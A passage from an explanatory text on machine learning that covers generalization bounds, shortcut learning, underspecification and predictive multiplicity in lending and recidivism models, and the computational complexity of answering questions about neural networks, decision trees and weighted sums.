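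Regularization did not account for the difference either. It means using measures that discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely, such as penalizing large weights or randomly cropping the training images. These measures raised the Inception network's accuracy on the test images from 86% to about 89%, but it generalized well without them.

### Why large networks still generalize

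A useless bound isn't evidence that a network will do badly. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) notes that such bounds are only upper limits, and that learning succeeds on some problems even though no such bound holds for the whole class of functions. Researchers have also observed a pattern called double descent, in which a network's test error first falls as the network grows, then rises until the network is just large enough to fit the training set, and then often falls again. At that stage many functions fit the training data perfectly, and the test error depends on which one training finds.

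Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that theory from decades ago already covers this. Before seeing the data, one assigns each function h in H a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. The term ln|H| in the bound then becomes ln(1/P(h)). Equal weights give essentially the old bound. If functions with short descriptions get larger weights, a network that fits the data and compresses to a small file has a good guarantee, however many other functions its architecture could compute.

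Suppose a network trained on 50,000 images can be described in 2,000 bits, using a code chosen beforehand. Then, with 95% probability, its true error exceeds its training error by at most 12 percentage points. Ten-class random labels for 50,000 images contain about 166,000 bits of information, which a network that reproduces them has to store. At that description length, the bound is above 100 points and guarantees nothing. Unlike the classical bound, this one therefore distinguishes the two runs. Wilson cites work by Lotfi and colleagues that used this approach to show, with at least 95% probability, that a CIFAR-10 classifier with millions of parameters had an error of at most 16.6%.

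It is less clear why training should end at compressible functions. Gradient descent may tend to find them. When a weighted sum has more features than examples, stochastic gradient descent starting from zero finds the perfectly fitting solution whose squared weights have the smallest total. Zhang and colleagues proposed this as a partial explanation, but also found that smaller weights don't always go with lower test error. On handwritten digits, a preprocessing step cut the test error from 1.2% to 0.6%, while the length of the weight vector rose from about 220 to 390.

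Another suggestion is that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, most give functions that generalize. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, study a learner that picks one of these settings at random. Nobody could run it at scale, but nothing in its selection rule favors simplicity, so anything it achieves must come from the architecture. They prove that it generalizes if a much smaller network could also explain the data. A large network can reproduce the function of a small one with a huge number of weight settings, because many of its weights can then vary without affecting the result. With enough training examples, these settings far outnumber the ones that fit the examples but fail elsewhere. The amount of data needed depends on the sizes of both networks and is less than the large network's capacity would suggest. A weaker version of the result holds when some labels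 are wrong. Wilson reports related experiments by other researchers, who drew weights at random until they found a good fit and got test results competitive with ordinary training.

Sterkenburg and colleagues think that these accounts are incomplete. The classical theorem concerned the capacity of a whole class, while the newer explanations rely on the simplicity of the individual function, and how simple a function looks depends on the code used to describe it. They accept that compression bounds can give useful numbers, but only when the functions that fit the data happen to be short in the chosen code, which is an assumption about the data. Wilson's bound still works as a certificate despite this objection, because anyone who has a trained network can measure its training error and compressed size and compute the guarantee. The objection does count against treating the bound as a full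 explanation, because Madhow and Wang also have to assume that a small network fits the data, and neither result shows why that should be true of photographs or loan records.

### What the guarantee leaves out

If the lender meets all the conditions, with 2^20 candidate functions and a million loans, the training error is within 0.3 percentage points of the true error. The bound depends only on |H|, n and δ, not on how a function reaches its answers. A function that weighs debts and income gets the same guarantee as one that relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't connected to what the label means. The compression bound does depend on the individual function, but only on its length, and a shortcut may well be the shorter rule.

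The error rate in the bound is also an average over all applicants. If one applicant in a thousand belongs to some group, misclassifying every member of that group adds only 0.1 percentage points to the error rate, less than the 0.3 points of uncertainty that remain after a million loans.

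## Why the data leave open which features the function uses

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label but is unconnected to what the label means. It works only while the circumstances that linked it to the label last. A test set split off from the same data shares those circumstances, so the error rate on it doesn't show whether the function relies on a shortcut.

### Known shortcuts

Badgeley and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounded patient and healthcare variables*, trained a network to find hip fractures in X-ray images. It did moderately well on ordinary test images. But fractures were more common in the images from some scanners than from others, and a network can identify the scanner from the image. When the team tested the fracture classifier on images chosen so that fractures were equally common across scanners, kinds of patient and other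 hospital circumstances, it did no better than guessing.

Skin cancer classifiers have had a similar problem. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier study of a network that relied heavily on surgical ink around lesions that doctors had judged cancerous. The ink is a good predictor because it records a doctor's judgement, but a classifier meant to help the doctor reach that judgement will get the image before anyone has drawn on the skin.

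Text has shortcuts too. One standard language task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In the training data, pairs where it does follow tend to share many words, so a classifier can score well by checking for shared words. Such a classifier would wrongly label "the landlord sued the tenant" as following from "the tenant sued the landlord".

Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the task. Photographs of birds usually have nature in the background, so either the bird or the background may be enough to predict the label. Someone who also wants to recognize birds in street scenes has to know that the label refers to the animal's shape. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) points out that preferring colour or texture to shape would be sensible for traffic signs. A table of pixel values and labels doesn't contain the information about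 which preference suits the task.

### Simple features lower the loss first

Gradient descent tends to learn simple features before complicated ones, and shortcuts are often simple. Suppose a clerk at the bank that flags joint applications with exactly one signature (the XOR function) stamps most of the files that need attention, so that the stamp agrees with the label in 90% of cases. Each feature is either +1 or −1, and the classifier is a weighted sum whose weights all start at zero.

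Every file then gets a probability of 0.5, so every error p − y is either 0.5 or −0.5. The gradient for the stamp's weight, averaged over the files, is −0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = −0.4. The gradient for each partner's signature is zero, because the signature appears equally often with each label. So the first step changes only the stamp's weight.

A network can also learn the combination of signatures. But at the start of training, how strongly the gradient moves a unit towards that combination depends on how closely the unit's random weights already match it, and with many features they match it very little. The gradient moves weights towards the stamp from the first step. Once the weight on the stamp is large, the network makes only small errors on the 90% of files where the stamp indicates the correct class, so those files contribute little to the gradient.

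In a version of this problem, the network can learn the shortcut instead of the features that define the label. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses examples with d features, each +1 or −1. The label is the XOR of two of them. Another feature, the shortcut, agrees with the label in all but a share λ of examples, and the rest are noise. The network has one hidden layer of ReLUs and is trained by stochastic gradient descent on logistic loss, with fresh examples at every step.

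They proved that, as d grows, the trained network classifies almost every example correctly when the shortcut agrees with the label and almost every one incorrectly when it doesn't. In the proof, the weights on the shortcut first line up with the signs of the output weights and then grow exponentially. Their growth later slows because most examples already have a low loss. The weights for the XOR pattern stay small. Earlier work had shown that such a network learns XOR from about d examples, times some power of log d, when there is no shortcut, but that many examples are not enough when there is one.

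The theorem requires λ to shrink faster than 1/log d, so exceptions to the shortcut must become rarer as the number of features increases. The overall error rate then also goes to zero, so the classifier would look nearly perfect on an ordinary test. For a fixed share of exceptions, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence, which suggests that the network eventually learns XOR too but keeps the shortcut.

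A stronger shortcut can even help a network learn the intended rule. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences of five whole numbers. The label was whether the sum was odd or even, and the shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even. They counted a training run as successful if the network at some point correctly labeled all 2,048 test sequences for which the shortcut gave the wrong answer.

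| Share of training data where the shortcut is right | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 of 30 runs | 0 of 30 runs |
| 70% | 2 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| 90% | 0 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

(An attention head is a part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in the sequence.)

The proposed explanation also relies on vanishing errors. Once a network has learned the shortcut, the examples that fit it hardly affect the weights, and the exceptions supply most of the gradient. When the shortcut fit 90% of the examples, the gradient from the exceptions was on average about 9 times as large as the gradient from the other examples in the one-layer network and 17 times as large in the two-layer one. The two-layer network often switched to the true rule, while the one-layer network kept using the shortcut. The evidence for this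 mechanism is correlational. With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of 30 runs of the two-layer network reached the true rule, but 15 of those later lost it. Still, the result shows that a stronger shortcut doesn't always make the intended rule harder to learn. It needn't conflict with the theorem, because in these experiments at least a tenth of the examples contradicted the shortcut, and the networks went through the same data up to 15,000 times.

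### When more data removes a shortcut

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat the effect of more data as a problem of compression. Imagine sending the labels of N examples, in as few bits as possible, to someone who already has the inputs. You first send a rule that predicts the labels and then whatever information the rule leaves out. If the rule takes L bits to describe and leaves h bits per label, the total is

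L + N × h

A simple shortcut has a small L and a larger h. The intended rule takes more bits to describe but leaves fewer per label, so it becomes the cheaper choice once N exceeds

(L of the intended rule − L of the shortcut) / (h of the shortcut − h of the intended rule)

Suppose the intended rule takes 5,000 bits and is always right, while the shortcut takes 200 bits and is right 75% of the time, which leaves 0.81 bits per label. The switch to the intended rule then comes at about 5,900 examples. If the shortcut is right 90% of the time, it leaves only 0.47 bits per label, and the switch comes at about 10,200 examples.

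More data can also do harm on this account. An unreliable cue may be more complicated than the intended rule but predict the training labels better. With enough data, the better predictions outweigh the cue's longer description, so the learner adopts a cue it would have avoided with a smaller training set.

Marty and colleagues tested both predictions on networks that classified images of handwritten digits as below 5 or not. In one experiment, the digit's shape always indicated the correct label, and its colour did so in 75% of images. In another, the team flipped 15% of the labels, so shape matched the label only 85% of the time. They also used two colour codes with opposite meanings, each in half the images, and placed one of 100 patterns in a column of pixels at the edge of each image. Fifty patterns went with each code, so a network that memorized all 100 could identify the code and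 then predict every label from the colour.

The experiments tested which features a network relied on by shuffling one feature among the test images and measuring how far accuracy fell. With the simple colour cue, networks relied on colour when data was scarce and on shape when there was more. With the hidden patterns, networks relied most on shape at intermediate amounts of data and switched to the patterns with more data. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across settings with different amounts of noise and numbers of patterns.

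That is a close fit, but it comes from small networks and 32-by-32 images with neatly separated features. The trained networks also switched between features gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch. The result is further limited because Marty and colleagues estimated L from how quickly the same kind of network learns each feature when the others are uninformative. They therefore showed that a network's choice between features follows from how easily it learns each one separately, but not that it follows some independent measure of simplicity. A lender could not do the same calculation for its own classifier without already knowing which features compete.

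### Underspecification

Sometimes the best function for the training data must use a shortcut. If the surgical ink contains information that the rest of the image lacks, a classifier that ignores the ink will do worse on the usual test. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. They studied a different problem, in which a function without the fault would score just as well, but training may not produce it.

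They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many functions with about the same error on new data from the same source. To test for this, they trained the same network repeatedly on the same data, changing only the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices, such as the starting weights. They gave each version the usual test and one or more stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe a particular behaviour. A structural failure should make all the versions fail in the same way. If the versions score alike on the usual test but differently on a stress test, the data do not determine that behaviour.

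| Task | Versions | Usual test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (ResNet-50) | 50 | 75.9% accuracy, standard deviation 0.1 points | 19.7% on heavily pixelated photographs, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| Photographs (BiT, a larger network) | 30 | 86.2% accuracy, standard deviation 0.1 points | 46.2% on photographs with altered contrast, standard deviation 1.9 points |
| Working out whom a pronoun refers to (BERT) | 100 | 96.0% to 96.5% accuracy | correlation with job statistics from 0.26 to 0.51 |
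| Rating how similar two sentences are (BERT) | 100 | correlation with human ratings from 0.87 to 0.90 | correlation with job statistics from 0.3 to 0.7 |

The team trained five copies of BERT, a 2018 language model, from scratch and adapted each copy to each task twenty times. The stress test for pronouns used sentences such as "The mechanic phoned the customer because she had finished the repair" (an invented example), where the wording makes clear who "she" is. The team measured how much the model's answer changed when "she" became "he", and how closely that change tracked the share of women in the profession. Versions with almost the same accuracy differed widely in how much they relied on a gender stereotype.

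The medical results are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Ten versions of a network for diabetic eye disease varied more in performance on images from a camera missing from the training data than on the usual test. Ten versions of a classifier for skin conditions also varied in performance on particular skin types. The variation was larger than chance would easily explain for one of the well-represented types (p = 0.03) but not for another (p = 0.29), and D'Amour and colleagues call this analysis exploratory.

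Simple models can be underspecified too. The same team built 1,000 weighted sums that predict a person's eye pressure from genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together, so one can stand in for another. Each model used different stand-ins, and all did about equally well on British test subjects. Their performance varied far more on people from other backgrounds, and a model's rank among British subjects only weakly predicted its rank among the others (the rank correlation was 0.135).

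Changing the seed reveals only some of the functions that fit the data. To find others, Teney and colleagues trained several models at once and penalized any two that responded to the same changes in an image. On a task of answering questions about pictures, this produced three models that gave identical answers on most of the training and validation data. Heat maps suggested that the three relied on different parts of the pictures, though such maps may not be reliable.

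### The Rashomon set and predictive multiplicity

The Rashomon set contains all the models of a given kind that are almost as good as the best one. Let H be the set of candidate models, h* the one with the lowest error on the data, and ε a small tolerance. The Rashomon set is then

{ h in H : error(h) ≤ error(h*) + ε }

The name "Rashomon set" comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime. When models in the set give different answers for the same person, researchers call this predictive multiplicity.

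Take the lender's earlier rule and a slightly different one, with income again in tens of thousands:

A = 2 × income − 3 × missed payments − 4

B = 2 × income − 2 × missed payments − 5

An applicant who earns 60,000 and has missed three payments scores −1 under A and 1 under B, so A refuses her and B approves her. An applicant with a clean record and an income of 22,000 gets the opposite answers. Suppose that on 2,000 test loans, A and B each make 240 errors and give different answers on 120. Exactly one of them is right on each of those 120 loans, and since they make the same number of errors overall, each is right on 60. The lender therefore can't choose between them on accuracy, but the choice determines whether the first applicant gets her loan.

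Two classifiers that each have an error rate of 12% can disagree on between 0% and 24% of cases, reaching 24% if they never err on the same case. D'Amour and colleagues' versions of ResNet-50 had almost the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, yet two versions disagreed on 16% of those photographs on average. The average disagreement rose to 51% on photographs with unusual backgrounds and viewpoints.

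Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* that such disagreement matters under EU law. The AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy from high-risk systems, which include many of those used in employment and education. On their reading, providers must report performance for specific persons as well as for whole datasets. If equally accurate models disagree about one applicant, that is evidence that the answer for that applicant is unreliable, which an overall accuracy of 88% would not reveal.

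Frohnapfel and colleagues propose a "conflict ratio", which measures how much the models disagree about each person. It resembles an older measure called self-consistency, the probability that two models drawn at random give the same answer. If 70% of the models approve an applicant, that probability is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. If all of them approve her, it is 1. Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend that providers retrain their model with other starting weights, settings or samples of the data, and pass on information about conflicts to whoever uses the system.

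Their legal argument rests on the text of the Act because no court has yet ruled on these provisions. They wrote while the EU was still debating whether to postpone the high-risk duties, which now start in December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026).

Models may agree and still all be wrong, as Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) stress in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*. If every version of a skin cancer classifier relies on ink, retraining it will reveal no conflict. A low conflict ratio is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right, though a high one is a good reason to have a person check the case.

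Researchers have to measure how common conflicts are in each case. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, examined RisCanvi, a system that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether inmates will return to prison. They assembled data on 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, with 43 features for each and an overall recidivism rate of 39%. They searched for scoring rules with whole-number weights that were about as accurate as the best one, and tested them on the 2019 releases.

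Singh and Castillo found many such rules with different weights, but the rules disagreed about individual inmates much less than the theoretical worst case allows. So a large Rashomon set doesn't by itself make decisions arbitrary. The result may not carry over to neural networks, though, because two restrictions left less room for disagreement. All the rules were weighted sums, and Singh and Castillo fixed the direction in which each feature could move the score, so that progress in rehabilitation could only lower it.

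For the remaining conflicts, they suggest giving each inmate the lowest risk that any of the rules assigns. No inmate could then complain that an equally good rule would have rated him lower. But the policy labels someone high-risk only if every rule does, so it will miss at least as many future recidivists as any single rule in the set. Outside auditors had already criticized RisCanvi for missing too many.

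### What accuracy is evidence of

If many functions fit the data equally well, accuracy is no evidence about which of them training has found. A result favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under the first. Suppose a function based on the bone and a function based on the scanner would each classify 90% of X-rays correctly. A score of 90% is then equally probable under both hypotheses, so it doesn't change their relative odds.

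The argument applies only to functions with the same accuracy. The clerk's stamp agrees with the label in 90% of the bank's files, so a classifier that uses nothing else can't score above about 90%. A score of 97% would show that the classifier uses the signatures or some other feature, though it may still use the stamp as well.

D'Amour and colleagues' measurements show how well small differences in accuracy predict behaviour on the stress tests. The rank correlation between accuracy and reliance on the stereotype was 0.08 for the pronoun task and 0.21 for sentence similarity, neither clearly different from zero. But in the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, more accurate versions also tended to handle spelling mistakes better, with correlations of about 0.4. Accuracy therefore weakly predicts some behaviours, and one has to run the stress tests to learn which.

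A more hopeful objection is that where two equally accurate models disagree about whether an applicant will repay, one must be wrong, and labelled examples of similar applicants may show which. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, use this idea to reduce disagreement between models. They find the two models that disagree most on a validation set, select cases where the same model gives the higher prediction, and check which model does worse on those cases. They then move that model's predictions towards the labels and the average prediction of all the models, and repeat. This often brought disagreement close to zero with competitive accuracy.

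So checking the right subset of the same labels can provide information that the total error rate leaves out. However, the procedure only works where the models disagree on examples with known labels. If every validation image with a fracture comes from one scanner and every image without a fracture comes from another, a function based on the bone and a function based on the scanner give the same answers on all of them. Haghighat and colleagues also note that reconciling pairs of models doesn't correct a fault that all the models share.

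### Choosing a less discriminatory model

When equally accurate models differ in how they treat groups, a developer can pick the one with the smallest gaps between groups and lose almost no accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues' results are encouraging, since some of their language models got pronouns right as often as the others while relying much less on stereotypes.

Singh and Castillo did this for prison inmates. They grouped inmates by age, sex and nationality, and compared how often a rule wrongly labelled members of each group as future recidivists and how often it missed actual recidivists. They then searched the Rashomon set for the rule with the smallest maximum gap between any two groups. The resulting rules were more accurate than RisCanvi and had smaller gaps. Singh and Castillo also cite earlier work showing that a model drawn at random from such a set may discriminate significantly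 more than the best one available, which is a risk for developers who don't search.

The objection is sound, so multiplicity is not simply a defect. But the search depends on reliable error rates for every group. Only 655 of the 17,542 releases were of women, so the figures for young foreign women, for example, must rest on very few people. The search also reduces only the gaps that someone has chosen to measure. Among D'Amour and colleagues' 100 versions of the classifier that compares sentences, success on one stress test mostly did little to predict success on a test of a different weakness. A developer who picks a model because it treats men and women alike may therefore have learned little about how it treats people who differ in some other way.

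## What it means for a decision function to be hard to inspect

Test results can leave open which features a classifier uses, and so can a full list of its parameters. The small Inception network that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 had about 1.65 million weights, which would fill 3,300 pages at 500 numbers a page. Anyone with the trained network could print them all, and a patient reader could use the printout to work out by hand which class the network assigns to any image. But the reader would still not know whether the network recognizes ships by their shape or by the water around them.

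### Three kinds of opacity

In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell (2016) distinguishes three reasons why people can't see how systems such as spam filters and credit scores reach their results. Companies and states keep some systems secret. Many people lack the technical training to understand the ones they can see. Some opacity comes from machine learning itself and the scale at which it is useful, because adjusting a huge number of parameters at once need not produce a rule that suits human reasoning.

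A court can end secrecy by ordering a lender to hand over its files, and an applicant without training can hire an expert. Neither step removes the opacity that comes from the method, since the expert would still have to make sense of the 3,300 pages. This might still be only a lack of skill, if a clever enough expert could understand them. Complexity theory is relevant to that possibility because it describes limits on what any reasoner, human or computer, can work out in a reasonable time.

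### The argument and its premises

A decision function is opaque when people cannot answer the questions about it that they need answered. The case that trained networks are opaque even to experts with full access has four premises:

1. To inspect a function is to answer certain questions about it.
2. A network's individual weights have no meaning on their own, so nobody can read the answers off the list.
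3. There are too many possible inputs to try them all.
4. No short general method gets the answers from the weights.

Understanding a function seems to be different from being able to answer questions about it. Someone who knows the rules of chess understands them completely and still can't say whether White can force a win. A regulator with a machine that answered every question about a network might still not understand the network. But an applicant needs to know what would get her the loan, and a regulator needs to know whether postcode ever decides a case, even if nobody understands the network.

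A single weight can lack a meaning of its own, as in the XOR network. The order of the units is also arbitrary. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their weights, doesn't change any score, so a layer of 64 units can be written out in about 10^89 equivalent orders. Meaning may still lie in larger groups of weights, just as words have meaning though their individual letters don't. A network therefore can't be understood by reading its list of weights line by line, but there may be some other way to read it.

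A hundred yes-or-no features allow about 10^30 different applications, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need 40 trillion years to try them all. But anyone who reads a rule that approves incomes above 20,000 can tell what it does without trying every income. For some other questions, a sample is enough. By Hoeffding's inequality, 20,000 random applications are enough to estimate the share that a classifier approves to within one percentage point, with 95% probability. The same sample has a 98% chance of containing no example of a pattern that affects one application in a million. So the number of inputs matters mainly for questions about rare cases or about every case. Even then, it matters only if there is no quicker way to find the answer, and the argument depends most heavily on this condition.

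### Four questions about a decision

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, made that premise exact. They considered classifiers whose input features are all yes-or-no answers, and studied four questions:

- **Smallest change:** can changing at most k of the applicant's answers reverse the decision?
- **Smallest sufficient set:** do k or fewer of her answers fix the decision, whatever the other answers are?
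- **Checking a set:** does this particular set of answers fix the decision?
- **Counting completions:** given some of the answers, how many ways of filling in the rest does the classifier accept?

Suppose a lender adds up the weights of all the "yes" answers, with an offset of −1, and approves anyone whose score is above zero. A refused applicant gave these answers:

| Feature | Weight | Her answer | Change in score if she switches |
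|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | −8 | yes | +8 |
| Other large debts | −4 | yes | +4 |
| Owns a home | +2 | no | +2 |
| Has a guarantor | +2 | no | +2 |
| Steady job | +4 | yes | −4 |

Her score is −8 − 4 + 4 − 1 = −9. We can find the smallest change that reverses the decision by sorting the features by how far switching each one moves the score towards approval, as in the table, and switching them from the top until the decision changes. Without the missed payment her score is −1, and without the debts as well it is 3, so two changes are enough. One is too few because no single switch adds more than 8. Sorting is quick even with a million features, and the method works for every weighted sum of yes-or-no answers because each switch adds the same amount whatever the other answers are. No set of k switches can therefore raise the score more than the top k.

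The weights also make it easy to check whether a set of answers is enough to determine the decision. The missed payment alone guarantees this refusal, because even with the best possible answer to every other question the score is 4 + 2 + 2 − 8 − 1 = −1. Counting how many combinations of answers lead to approval takes more work. Among applicants with a steady job and no missed payment, seven of the eight possible combinations of answers to the other three questions lead to approval. The exception is large debts with neither a home nor a guarantor. Eight cases are easy to check, but the number doubles with each additional unanswered question.

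### Why sorting fails for a network

In a neural network, the effect of changing one feature depends on the values of the others. Changing any single feature may leave the score the same, while changing some group of five reverses the decision. With a hundred features, there are about 75 million groups of five to check.

Barceló and colleagues proved that finding the smallest change is hard for networks by showing that it includes a problem already known to be hard, called vertex cover. Imagine a town that wants to post as few guards as possible at its road junctions, with a guard at one end or the other of every street. Let each junction be a yes-or-no feature x, which is 1 if it has a guard. For a street between junctions u and v, the unit f(1 − xu − xv) gives 1 if neither end has a guard and 0 otherwise. (As before, f replaces negative totals with zero.) A network with one such unit per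 street can compute

g = 0.5 − (the sum of f(1 − xu − xv) over all streets)

which is positive only if every street has a guard. This is a simpler network than the one in the published proof, but the reasoning is the same. With no guards anywhere the score is negative, and the smallest change that makes it positive is the smallest set of guards that covers the town. A fast method for finding the smallest change in every network would therefore also solve the guard problem, for which nobody has found a fast general method in more than fifty years.

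Every unit in this network has an obvious meaning, and one sentence can explain the whole rule. But the smallest change is still hard to find if the town is large. So making a network's parts readable would not make every question about it easy to answer.

### How hard each question is

Computer scientists sort problems into classes according to how the work grows with the size of the input:

- **PTIME** contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. Such methods take "polynomial time".
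- **NP** contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. For the smallest change, the proof is an altered application, which anyone can run through the classifier.
- **coNP** contains the problems in which every "no" has such a proof. To show that a set of answers doesn't fix the decision, it is enough to produce one application with those answers and the opposite result.
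- **Σ2p** contains the problems that would be in NP if the computer could get instant answers to other NP problems along the way. The search for a smallest sufficient set belongs here because each proposed set needs a check against all its completions.
- **#P** contains the counting versions of NP problems, which ask how many solutions there are.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. Researchers strongly believe, but have not proved, that NP-complete problems have no polynomial-time method, that Σ2p-complete problems are harder, and that #P-complete problems are harder still.

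Barceló and colleagues compared networks to weighted sums and to decision diagrams. A decision diagram is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions in which branches may merge and no question appears twice on any route. Decision trees are a special case.

| Question | Decision diagram | Weighted sum (perceptron) | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | PTIME | PTIME | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient set | NP-complete | PTIME | Σ2p-complete |
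| Checking a set | PTIME | PTIME | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | PTIME | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Networks are harder than decision diagrams on all four questions and harder than weighted sums on three. Neither diagrams nor weighted sums are easier overall. These complexity classes don't distinguish deep networks from shallow ones, because the problems are already hard with a few layers. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) later proved that finding a smallest sufficient set is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP, with only one hidden layer. Barceló and colleagues did find a difference between deep and shallow networks using a finer theory, which treats the number of changes k separately from the size of the network. Under that theory, the smallest change is harder to find with 36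 layers than with 6, provided that another unproved conjecture holds and the weights don't have too many digits.

The four questions each start from a single application, complete or partial, but a regulator may want to know something about the whole function, such as whether a hyphen in the surname ever changes the decision. For networks, this question is also NP-complete. Barceló and colleagues show that a network can compute any logical formula, so a network can be built that approves applicants whose surname has a hyphen and whose other answers make some formula true, and refuses everyone else. The hyphen then matters exactly when some combination of answers makes the formula true, and deciding whether a formula can be true is the original NP-complete problem. With a weighted sum, it can also be hard to tell whether the hyphen ever changes a decision, but the sign of its weight gives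 the direction of any change. If the weight is negative, adding a hyphen can never turn a refusal into an approval.

### Worst cases and real classifiers

These results are about the hardest cases in each class of models, and they don't show that any particular lender's network is one of them. Barceló and colleagues list this focus on worst cases as a limitation of their work.

Brute force is sometimes enough. A hundred yes-or-no features allow only 166,750 ways to change up to three answers, and a computer can quickly run a small network on all of them. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, prove that this approach takes polynomial time for any fixed number of changes and any classifier that itself runs in polynomial time. But it soon becomes impractical, since a picture of 3,072 black-or-white pixels has about 2 × 10^15 sets of five pixels. Larger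 searches can use satisfiability solvers, programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true and often succeed on large practical problems. A computer can efficiently translate any problem in NP into such a formula, but it probably can't do so for Σ2p-complete problems.

Trained networks might also have some structure that makes hard questions easy. Adolfi and colleagues accept that this is possible but think the evidence so far is against it, since existing methods for analysing networks often give conflicting results. That is fairly weak evidence, because methods can disagree for other reasons, such as different definitions of what they are looking for. The theory supports a narrower claim without this evidence, which is that no fast method gives the right answer for every network if the usual conjectures are true. A lender who gets an answer from a fast method therefore needs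 some further reason to trust it.

### Hard questions about readable models

The table gives a reason not to equate opacity with computational hardness. Counting completions is #P-complete for both a plain weighted sum and a network, yet most people consider weighted sums readable.

Counting the inputs that a weighted sum accepts is much easier when the weights are small whole numbers, because one can go through the features one at a time and tally how many combinations give each total. With a hundred features and weights between −10 and 10, there are at most 1,001 possible totals, so the count takes about 100,000 steps instead of the 10^30 needed to check every combination. Barceló and colleagues show that counting for networks stays #P-complete even with small whole-number weights. They also show that, for a weighted sum with any weights, a fast method can estimate the count to within any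 chosen percentage of the true value. Under standard assumptions, no such method exists for networks. An estimate within 10% of the true count would be zero only when the true count is zero, so it would reveal whether the network accepts any input at all, which is an NP-complete question.

*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) studies ensembles, which combine the votes of several models. For ensembles of decision trees and for ensembles of weighted sums, all four questions have the same complexity as for neural networks. This holds even when every tree is very small, as long as there can be many trees. If the number of trees is fixed, three of the questions can be answered in polynomial time, and only finding the smallest sufficient set stays hard, as it is for a single tree.

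Two weighted-sum models that are easy to read separately can be hard to inspect in combination. Suppose a lender approves applicants only if they pass two scorecards. The first requires the weights of their "yes" answers to add up to at least 1,000,000, and the second requires the same total to be at most 1,000,000. An applicant passes both only if the total is exactly 1,000,000. Deciding whether any combination of answers gives a chosen total is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete and which Bassan and colleagues use in their proof. The problem is hard only when the numbers are long, since the tally method handles short ones.

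Ordyniak and colleagues found similar problems in models that people usually call transparent. For a single decision tree, it is easy to find a sufficient set of answers from which none can be dropped, but hard to find the smallest such set. For a list of if-then rules, even the first task is hard, and it stays hard when every rule is short. These tasks become manageable when there are only a few rules.

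So even when a model is open to view, questions about its behaviour can be hard to answer. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their measure is the right definition of interpretability, and Bassan and colleagues distinguish "computational interpretability" from human understanding. The two can conflict. Bassan and colleagues recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones because the computations are easier, but a person might find the shallow trees easier to read. The case for simpler models therefore depends heavily on keeping them small, since both people and computers can handle a model with only five rules.

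### Settling for less than the exact answer

A refused applicant may not need the smallest change that would get her the loan. She might be content with any reasonably short list of changes, and a fast procedure can produce a list that works. It starts with the answers of someone the classifier approved and replaces those that differ from the applicant's with her own, one at a time, keeping each replacement only if the classifier still approves. It stops when any further single replacement would bring back the refusal. The remaining differences are the list of changes. With a hundred features, this takes at most 5,050 runs of the classifier. The list may be much longer than necessary, and it may include changes she can't make.

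Finding the smallest set of answers that fixes a decision remains hard even if the set only has to fix it with a given probability, such as 90%, when the other answers are random. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) studied this relaxed problem in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*. In its exact form it is probably harder than the original, because checking a set now requires a count. If a small error near the 90% threshold is acceptable, sampling makes the check easy, but finding the smallest set is still hard. Unless PTIME and NP are the same, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, where d is the number of features and α is any number above zero. With 1,000 features and α = 0.1, that factor is about 500, so a method with such a guarantee could return all 1,000 features when two would do.

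These limits apply to guarantees, and a method without one may still do well on real classifiers. Most popular techniques for approximate explanation come without a guarantee, so people have to judge them by tests.

### Finding circuits inside a network

Many researchers also want to know which parts of a network produce its answer, and they hope to find small circuits. A circuit is a set of units that gives the same answer as the whole network when all the other units are off. Small circuits would help because a person might be able to inspect twenty units but can't inspect a million.

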